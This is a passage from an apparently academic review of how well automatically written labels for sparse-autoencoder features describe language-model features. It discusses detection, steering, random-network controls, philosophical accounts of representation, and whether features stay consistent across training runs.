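The experts knew that some of these features differed. They noted that one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in several languages, but this was missing from the labels.

All 101 labels could still be true. If each feature is active on plural nouns and on little else, each label's high detection score is warranted, because detection compares a label with one feature at a time. McCann's finding is therefore a problem for treating labels as names, and for any claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to do something. It is a weaker objection to treating labels as descriptions, because the same description can be true of many features.

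McCann proposes measuring the difference with a test called discrimination scoring. The tester finds other features whose activity is similar to D's. Suppose feature 88 is one of them, and D responds more to employment contracts while 88 responds more to leases. The tester collects pairs of texts, one that activates only D and one that activates only 88, and the judge uses D's label to pick the text more likely to activate D. The label "legal contracts" fits both texts, so the judge has to guess and is right about half the time. With the label "employment contracts", the judge would be right much more often. McCann estimates that the test, with eight similar features and four pairs for each, would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

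McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is harder to defend as a measure of truth, because if an editor also gave feature 88 the label "legal contracts", the score for D's label would fall from 86% to 43% even though D and its label had not changed.

The numbers may also exaggerate the problem. Many of the 722 features concern whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural, so they are more likely to share labels than features chosen at random from a dictionary. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat at least as often as the experts' labels, but has not tested this.

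### The same meaning in another script

Another way to test a label is to change everything about a text except what the label mentions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) did this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and prepared paraphrases that native speakers checked. The model was Google's Gemma-3-27B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then kept those whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". If such a feature tracks the content its label describes, it should also be active on the other versions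 of the sentence. Its miss rate is the share of those versions on which it is inactive, much like D's 40% miss rate on contract passages.

| Version of the sentence | Miss rate at layer 16 | Miss rate at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, near the end of the network, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In a manual check of some features that had missed a version, the labels mostly fitted the features' top contexts, so readers of these labels would not have expected the failures. Karne suggests the model has seen less Cyrillic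 Serbian, which is rarer on the web.

Karne acknowledges that the comparison of English with Serbian is somewhat unfair, because the features were chosen for responding to English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. But the study measured activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature could be active earlier in the sentence and still count as a miss.

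The study may also reveal more about the features than about their labels. When selecting features, Karne checked that each label was about content and that the feature responded to the sentence, but not that the label fitted the sentence. When Karne included features whose labels weren't about content, the miss rates were statistically indistinguishable. Features seem to respond less reliably to Serbian, whatever their labels. A label such as "Olympic athletes" is then misleading because people assume it applies in every language.

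Whether the Serbian results refute a label depends on which inputs the label covers. They count against "active on sentences about Olympic athletes", but not against "active on English sentences about Olympic athletes". Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point about controls, which should keep fixed whatever is irrelevant to the claim. A feature for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for the word "lessee" needn't stay active when the text is translated into Serbian. Karne recommends reading automatic labels as claims about the inputs that the model represents best.

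### Good scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned nothing gets low label scores, as it should if a high score shows that a network has learned a concept. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on each trained model and on several versions with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the labels. Their main measure was fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation and gives scores that correlate with simulation scores.

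In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores, and for the largest model the scores overlapped. In another control, the researchers took a trained model and replaced its input with random noise, so that the same word had a different starting activation each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the judge was not simply approving every label.

Labels for a random network's features can score well because the network still treats its input consistently. Each time "lessee" appears, the network receives the same list of numbers, and the random weights change that list without erasing the differences between words. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on "lessee" and almost nowhere else. The label "the word 'lessee'" is true of this feature, so its high score is correct, but it doesn't describe anything the network has learned, because the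 weights are random.

Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference, because a simple label can be as accurate as a sophisticated one.

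The result does not hold for every model. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found learned computations, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

This differs from the random networks that passed Sutter and colleagues' swap tests, where a flexible alignment map could supply the algorithm that the network lacked. Here, the features of a random network really are active where their labels predict, without such a map, so on the descriptive position those labels are true. The control refutes only the further inference from "this label predicts when D is active" to "the network has learned to represent contracts".

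Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, keeping the trained language model but making parts of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay fairly close to a random starting direction. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

This result is less damaging to labels than it appears, because a feature's activity depends on the encoder, which was trained without constraints in this version. The decoder directions could also change somewhat. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but it could still reach a similarity as high as 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting direction.

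The version most relevant to when a feature is active used random encoder weights and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect the loss of learning. But 30% is still a lot for features with random encoder weights. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, the size used in this experiment, it would be about 22,000 usable labels.

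### Whether the tester's choices make a score conventional

Every score depends on the texts, the threshold and the judge. For texts, the share of contracts in the collection and the difficulty of the counterexamples can both change the result. The threshold matters just as much. Suppose the researcher goes back to her 1,000 passages and changes only the level at which D counts as active:

| D counts as active above | Active passages | Active passages that fit the label | Precision | Recall |
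|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 42 | 84% | 47% |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 24% | 100% |

A defender and a critic of the label "legal contracts" could both report its recall correctly, the defender at an activation threshold of 2 and the critic at 0. Heap and colleagues count any activation above zero, as does Karne, so both sets of results include weak activations, which fitted the label worst in Bricken and colleagues' Arabic example.

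A label's score depends on how the judge interprets its words. Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues each used one language model both to write labels and to judge them. If that model takes "legal contracts" to include statutes in both tasks, the label can score well even though a lawyer would call it wrong. The score then measures what the phrase conveys to that model, not whether the phrase is true in ordinary English.

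The result also depends on the judge's instructions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge to select high-quality features, and tells it not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. "Legal contracts" might fail for this reason, though it could do well in detection, where knowing the topic is often enough. The detection judge would be assessing whether D is active somewhere in passages about contracts, while the *SAEVerbalizer* judge would be assessing whether the words on which D is active have something to do with contracts.

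Once a researcher has stated the texts, the threshold and the judge, the network determines D's precision and recall, so she may hope for 90% and get 60%. The results depend on her choices, but that doesn't make them conventional. Water's boiling point likewise depends on the pressure, and falls from 100°C at sea level to about 93°C at 2,000 metres. Nobody chose the boiling point at each pressure by agreement, and a person who says that water boils at 93°C at sea level is wrong.

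The standard for passing is still a convention. Nothing about D determines whether 60% precision is good enough for the catalogue, or whether zero or 1 is the right threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such choices as value-laden, because they depend on what people want from an explanation. They quote a saying that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and an extended version that adds the choice of a metric. Someone who needs a guarantee about a dangerous system should demand a higher standard than someone who is exploring out of curiosity. These purposes give people reasons for their choices, so the choices need not be arbitrary.

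Researchers can also vary a choice, such as the labeller or the model, to see how much it matters. Karne repeated the tests with labels from a second language model and on two smaller versions of Gemma. Each time, the features in the later layers missed Serbian in Cyrillic script more often than Serbian in Latin script. That pattern would be hard to attribute to one choice of labeller or model.

The descriptive position requires researchers to state their conditions before they see the results. If feature D is not active on Serbian contracts, a researcher may reasonably narrow the label to "legal contracts in English" and test it on new text. But if she adds an exception after every failure and never tests the revised label, it will eventually become a list of the passages on which D was active, and she couldn't use it to predict whether D will be active on a new passage.

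## Tests of whether a label describes what a feature does

The label "legal contracts" could perfectly predict when D is active, but adding more of D might make the model write recipes. The label would then mislead someone who wants the model to write contracts. To find out how a feature affects the output, researchers steer along its direction while the model is writing and read the result.

In the earlier example, D's direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the activation at "lessee" is (2, 1, 0). Steering with a coefficient of 5 adds (4, 3, 0), so the later layers receive (6, 4, 0). A coefficient of −1.2 cancels D's contribution, because D's activation at "lessee" is 1.2. Stronger suppression does more than switch the feature off. A coefficient of −5, for example, gives (−2, −2, 0). D's activation is never negative, so no amount of D corresponds to this state, and the network may never reach it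 on its own.

Steering tests a different claim from detection, partly because it uses different parameters. D's encoder weights and threshold determine when D is active, whereas steering uses D's decoder direction. The encoder weights and decoder direction are the same in this example, but an SAE can learn different ones. The effect of steering also depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation.

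### Confident explanations of neurons

Researchers found a gap between the two claims when they were still labelling single neurons. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the explanations with the best simulation scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Even these had a precision of only 64% and a recall of 50%. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

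The simulation scores had missed such errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but never on "2001", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will rarely include "2001", so the score can be perfect even though the explanation is wrong about half of what it covers.

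Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected how the model used the concept. For a neuron that supposedly stands for years, they describe having the model complete "The year after 2000 is" while replacing the neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2023 is". This is an interchange intervention on a single neuron. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now output "2024". They found no evidence that the neurons affected how the model used the concepts that the explanations assigned to them.

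This is strong evidence against "the model keeps the year in this neuron", but weaker evidence that the neuron has nothing to do with years, because if fifty neurons all carry the year, replacing the value of one may change nothing. Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons were the right unit to explain. SAE features were supposed to be better units, but their labels also came from the contexts that activated them most.

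### Labels written from outputs

One remedy is to write labels from a feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to do this. In VocabProj, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes a single calculation, but it ignores anything later layers might do. In TokenChange, they hold the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and list the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list into a label.

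To compare these labels with ordinary ones, they had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they steered along the labelled feature, then along each of two random features. A judge read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it. This test is fairly lenient, since a guess would be right a third of the time and the label only has to fit better than two random alternatives.

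Labels from top contexts were better at predicting activity, and labels from outputs were better at matching the steered text, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined the two kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. For example, one feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but steering along it promoted the idea of war. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. The output labels also helped researchers find texts that activated some features they had thought were dead. A feature's effects can therefore be a clue to its inputs, though neither guarantees the other.

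Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature an input score for how well its top contexts describe its activity and an output score for its effect on the model's output. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to the token "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school".

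A label can fail a steering test even when it correctly describes what the feature detects. A feature that detects the word "primary" may promote "school", because "school" often follows "primary" and the model is trying to predict the next token. A tester who expects steering to produce "primary" is assuming that a feature promotes whatever it detects.

Steering can also fail because the tester chose the wrong layer or used too small a coefficient. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to respond within the range of coefficients tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity most closely tracks a behaviour are not reliably the best ones for steering towards it. Both results make it risky to infer a feature's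 effects from its label, or to call the label false after one failed attempt at steering.

### The self-disclaimer feature

Researchers who check a label by steering often use one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this covers only one cell of a grid whose columns are steering coefficients and whose rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions.

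Their main example is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its top contexts often opened with remarks that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five steering strengths. Activations at this layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a coefficient of 500 adds a vector about a third as long.

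| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of vocabulary (no steering = 1) | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Adding more of the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the feature simply made the model disclaim. At +500, a contemplative voice often replaced them. The model answered the question about sentience by saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature at its usual strengths, but not what its direction does across the whole range.

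The last two columns weaken this conclusion. At +1000, the model's answers are so repetitive that the absence of disclaimers is weak evidence. Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, and most of the contemplative answers repeated the same phrases. The checks researchers normally use flagged none of the answers at +500, because they only detect very short answers, one character many times in a row, or the same word six times in a row. The researchers added the measures of variety and repetition to detect this problem, but have not checked them against human ratings.

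They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature had a similar label. With a coefficient of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share that spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal. If every answer used "we", the 61% with a disclaimer must have done both, although they describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer. If the label is right, subtracting the feature should also reduce disclaimers, as it did. The Gemma result therefore shows more clearly that the label was incomplete than that it was false.

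This study doesn't show how common such cases are. One of two other Qwen features, labelled "humans creating art", behaved much as a simple label would predict. As its coefficient rose from −1000 to +500, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% to 98.6%. The other seemed to change its effect at +1000, but 89% of the answers at that setting were word loops or gibberish. The researchers also tested 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. It flagged one, which was producing repetitive nonsense, and missed the self-disclaimer feature.

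### New labels from steered text

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how much the label depended on the texts used to produce it by asking a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to label the Qwen feature again without telling it where the texts came from. In two runs, the model saw the four texts with the strongest activity. Both labels described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half the texts began with one. In two other runs, the model saw 12 texts written with steering at +500 and gave identical labels, which described a philosophical framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic".

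The researchers take this as evidence that steering reveals something top contexts miss. It may also show that the original label summarised the top contexts poorly. The label "introspective reflection" would have made a contemplative voice much less surprising. The steered texts answered questions about soup, car engines and flat tyres as well as introspective questions, while the unsteered texts were all introspective. A labeller who saw only the unsteered texts could hardly have noticed that the framing spread to "any topic". A fairer comparison would show both labellers the same mixture of questions.

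### Random directions and hidden roles

Any large push might disturb a model, so a steering test needs a comparison with pushes in random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison for a different experiment, in which they suppressed the self-disclaimer feature together with one feature for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. At −500, the model still wrote readable recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when any one of the three was suppressed. When all three were suppressed, it kept the outline of a recipe but filled it with invented words, as in "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

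They then steered along 50 random directions, each scaled to change the length and angle of the activations by about as much as suppressing the three features had. A detector flagged this kind of placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers (9.7%) with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) with the random directions. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers. The random directions also reduced the variety of the text, to 0.65 of normal compared with 0.56 for the three features, but they rarely produced placeholder text.

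Random pushes also did much less damage than suppressing the features on Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, however, suppressing one feature hard enough did about as much damage as suppressing three, so it is less clear that the combination mattered there.

Testing a label by suppressing one feature can miss part of what the feature does, because others compensate. A label such as "philosophy of mind" doesn't indicate that the feature helps to keep soup in a soup recipe. But this control doesn't cover the disclaimer experiment, so some of the fall from 87.5% to 34.4% could be the effect of any large push, although a random push seems unlikely to produce so much contemplative vocabulary.

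### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labels from Neuronpedia for features in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as its label suggests. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering along it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

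A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff" in "coffin" as well as in "coffee". The researchers then suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about people at a funeral who "lowered the". The unsteered model used the word "coffin", but the steered model used others, such as "casket". The activation test and the steering test both favour a label about spelling.

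For other features, the effects of steering matched the label less closely. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers steered along it and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at every strength they tried. Steering along a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at a coefficient of 2. These are single completions, and a small amount of steering can switch a model from one likely answer to another, so the change to soccer may mean very little. Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples, not as an estimate of how often labels fail.

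They conclude that people concerned with safety should ask less about what a feature represents and more about what happens when someone manipulates it, just as regulators can approve a drug after careful trials even if nobody fully understands how it works. On this view, the most useful label would be less like a description and more like the instructions on a medicine bottle, giving the strength and layer to use and the likely side effects. That suits someone who wants to steer a model, but someone who only monitors it needs to know when a feature is active, regardless of what amplifying it does.

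### When the two tests disagree

Suppose D is active on contracts and little else, but steering along it produces recipes at every strength that leaves the text readable. Whether the label "legal contracts" is false depends on what the person who wrote it meant.

If she meant only that D responds to contracts, the label is true, and the catalogue needs another entry for D's effects. If she also meant that D makes the model write contracts, the label is false, because D doesn't do that. The feature for business competition and war should be treated the same way, since "active on business competition" and "promotes war" are both true of it and don't conflict. The usual evidence for a label is the contexts where the feature is most active, so it seems best to read a label as a claim about activity unless someone has also tested the feature's effects.

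The Qwen feature fits neither diagnosis very well. Its label conflicts with the steering results, but a different label, "introspective reflection", roughly fits both the top contexts and the steered text. Researchers should check whether a better label would cover both properties of a feature before concluding that the two are unrelated.

The disagreement is more serious if the researcher says that D *represents* contracts and accepts either test as a way of finding out. Carnap's result about pairs of tests then implies that, given the results for D, she can't keep both tests as they stand. She can require a feature to pass both, as Freiesleben's definition does, in which case D does not represent contracts. She can also keep only one test, or stop using "represents" for features like D. The results for D don't determine which option she should take, so her choice is partly a convention.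 She might have a better reason for choosing if there were a good account of representation.

### Information, use and error

Philosophers have offered several such accounts, mostly with brains in mind. One tradition starts from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). On this approach, D's activity on contracts is some evidence that D represents them. But smoke doesn't represent fire in the way a sentence does, so many philosophers require more than carrying information.

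*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria for representation that Harding set out in a 2023 paper on language models. The activations must carry information about something, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the system must be able to misrepresent that thing. The self-disclaimer label meets some of these criteria better than others.

The evidence about what information the feature carries is four top contexts, two of which opened with a disclaimer. The feature may carry information about introspective talk in general, which often includes disclaimers. To distinguish introspective talk from disclaimers, a researcher could test the feature on introspective answers without disclaimers and on disclaimers about something else, such as a model's inability to give medical advice.

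Suppression is the better guide to whether the model uses a feature, because it interferes with what the feature normally contributes. At −500, where Qwen's text stays coherent, disclaimers fell only from 87.5% to 72.9%. At −1000 they nearly vanished, but most of the text became incoherent. Disclaimers fell more on Gemma, and the text stayed coherent. However, Harding requires the model to use the *information* the feature carries, and an effect on disclaimers does not by itself show this. Sutter and colleagues' parasite features show that one direction can combine information the model ignores with an unrelated effect on its output.

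The possibility of error is the hardest test to apply. If the feature became active while Qwen was writing an ordinary soup recipe, and this made the model interrupt the recipe to say that it had no feelings, that would look like a mistake. The contemplative recipes at +500 don't count, since the experimenters added the extra activity. The test also depends on what kind of content the feature has. The content could be false if it is "this is a disclaimer", but not if it is closer to "write a disclaimer", which is an instruction the model could fail to carry out.

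The paper that reports Harding's proposal disputes this criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. If that is right, the self-disclaimer label needs only better evidence that the feature carries the relevant information and that the model uses it.

### Structure and history

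On another account, internal states represent things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as on a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Williams points out that such correspondences are easy to find, which was Newman's objection to Russell. They matter only if the system uses them in a way that explains its success, as a rat might when it plans a route.

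Whether a single feature can qualify as a structural representation depends on what counts as exploiting a structure. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. On a loose definition, the cell qualifies because its two states mirror the presence and absence of ultrasound and the cricket uses them to escape. On a stricter definition, the animal must also use the relation between the states, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. The cricket doesn't use that relation, so under this definition its cell is only a detector.

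The self-disclaimer feature could meet the loose definition just by switching on at the right times in a way that helps the model. The strict definition requires the model to use some relation, and an obvious candidate is that more activity corresponds to more disclaiming. The steering results count against this, because disclaimers became rarer with both positive and negative steering. But the test is not decisive, since the unsteered rate was already near its maximum and the text at +500 was mostly repetitive. The "humans creating art" feature looks more promising, because philosophical vocabulary rose steadily with its coefficient until +500.

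In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look for content in a system's history. They imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. She can't tell from the program's arithmetic, because the same network with different training might have assessed people's politics or taste in films. Cappelen and Dever propose that the score is about credit risk because of its causal history, which includes training on the judgements of human credit assessors.

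Their example concerns a program's output, so a further step is needed to apply it to a feature. On such a view, the label "AI self-disclaimer" would be right if disclaimers in the training text had shaped the feature in the appropriate way. What happens at +500 would matter only as evidence about that history. The history may have two stages, because the dictionary for Qwen came from the base model, before the further training that made it an assistant. The base model used words such as "philosophy" and "reality" much less often than the assistant did when answering introspective questions, although the researchers had to ask it the questions in a different format.

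Steering alone can't establish how a feature arose. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to every steering coefficient, even if one got its weights from training on disclaimers and the other got them by chance. A causal-history account of content could still give their features different contents.

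## Whether separate dictionaries contain the same directions

D comes from a single SAE. A second SAE trained on the same network might contain no feature like D. A true statement about when D is active would still be true in that case, but a researcher who says that the network has a unit for contracts is claiming more. If something like D appeared in only one of ten training runs, D's label might describe how one SAE's training happened to go rather than how the network works.

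*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) points out that if features change from run to run, researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch.

### Matching two dictionaries

Feature 88 in one dictionary has no special connection with feature 88 in another, because SAEs learn their features in an arbitrary order. Researchers therefore compare the decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity:

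cos(d, e) = (d·e) / (|d| |e|)

Here |d| is the length of d. D's direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). If a feature in the second dictionary has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), both lengths are 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Researchers often count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two directions chosen at random would almost never meet this threshold in a space of 768 dimensions, where their similarity is nearly always between −0.1 and 0.1.

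The next step is to pair each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose each dictionary has three features and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The mean is 0.72, and two of the three pairs (67%) pass a threshold of 0.7. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.69, the mean would be almost the same, but none would pass. The mean and the share above a threshold can therefore give quite different impressions of the same dictionaries.

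### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

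Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia and found that they shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

A label can accurately predict a feature's activity even when a second run on the same data produces no such feature. Shared features had higher detection scores on average, but some features without a counterpart scored very well. One, labeled as responding to words common in formal and legal language, such as disclaimers and licensing terms, had a detection score of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and short connecting words, which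 scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its large contrast, so it isn't typical.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. Any one training run misses interpretable features that a complete list would have to contain, which supports the claim that the list is incomplete.

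Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose a consistency score called PW-MCC, which is the mean similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over n pairs

The score uses the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as identical. For TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations at each token, the score on Pythia 160M was about 0.80. Frequently active features were more consistent, with a mean similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the least.

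Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because 0.80 is a mean and 42% is a share. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder and decoder to agree on the partner. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half as large, on a different part of the model. They also reported the most consistent of several training settings, so 0.80 is an achievable score rather than the one a researcher should expect from a downloaded dictionary.

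### The same direction with different activity

Decoder similarity compares only the directions of two features, not when they are active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows how much this can matter, using networks that process images. For a feature such as D, Li measures how far its partner's contributions to the rebuilt activations differ from D's, relative to the size of D's:

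error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across the data, and r is the overall strength of the partner's activity divided by D's. If c = 0.95, ρ = 0.95 and r = 1, the error is 2 − 1.805, or about 0.20. If c and r stay the same but the features are often active in different places, so that ρ = 0.6, the error is 0.86. In the second case, a labeller might see quite different top contexts for two features with almost the same direction.

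Li then removed each feature from the network, separately removed its partner, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. So some features have similar effects on the output in separately trained SAEs, though the range is too wide to support a general rule. Li could not determine whether such features also kept their names, because the available object annotations covered too few features.

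### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a larger dictionary contains the same features as a smaller one plus extra detail. They used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and checked whether the smaller SAE then rebuilt activations more accurately.

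Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE usually improved its accuracy when added to it, which suggests that they carried information it lacked. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. A smaller dictionary can therefore miss information in the network's activations, however good its labels are.

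Simply adding a feature that had a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually made that SAE worse, because it then counted the same information twice. Many of these features were more specific versions of ones in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of them at once.

Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because SAE training rewards sparsity, it can favour a "blue square" feature in the larger dictionary even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

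The researchers looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This SAE rebuilt each direction from about four components on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. But "Albert Einstein" can be an accurate label for a feature even if the feature can be broken down further.

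### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call it feature splitting when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". If a researcher labels the first feature "starts with L", the label is wrong for every token that starts with a capital "L".

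D could split in the same way. A larger dictionary might have one feature for leases and another for employment contracts, and the label "legal contracts" would be too broad for either. This is fairly easy to fix, because people already distinguish leases from employment contracts. The researcher can narrow each label, or use both features together when she wants all contracts.

Absorption is harder to notice and repair. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to activate on words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a classifier trained on the activations could detect its first letter. A second feature activated on "short" instead.

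The reward for sparsity is again the cause. Suppose the activation at "short" is s + t, where s stands for starting with S and t for everything else about the word. An SAE could rebuild it from two active features, one with direction s and one with direction t. But it could also give the second feature the direction s + t and turn the first off whenever "short" appears, which rebuilds the same activation with only one active feature. The feature for "short" has then absorbed s, so it also encodes that the word starts with S.

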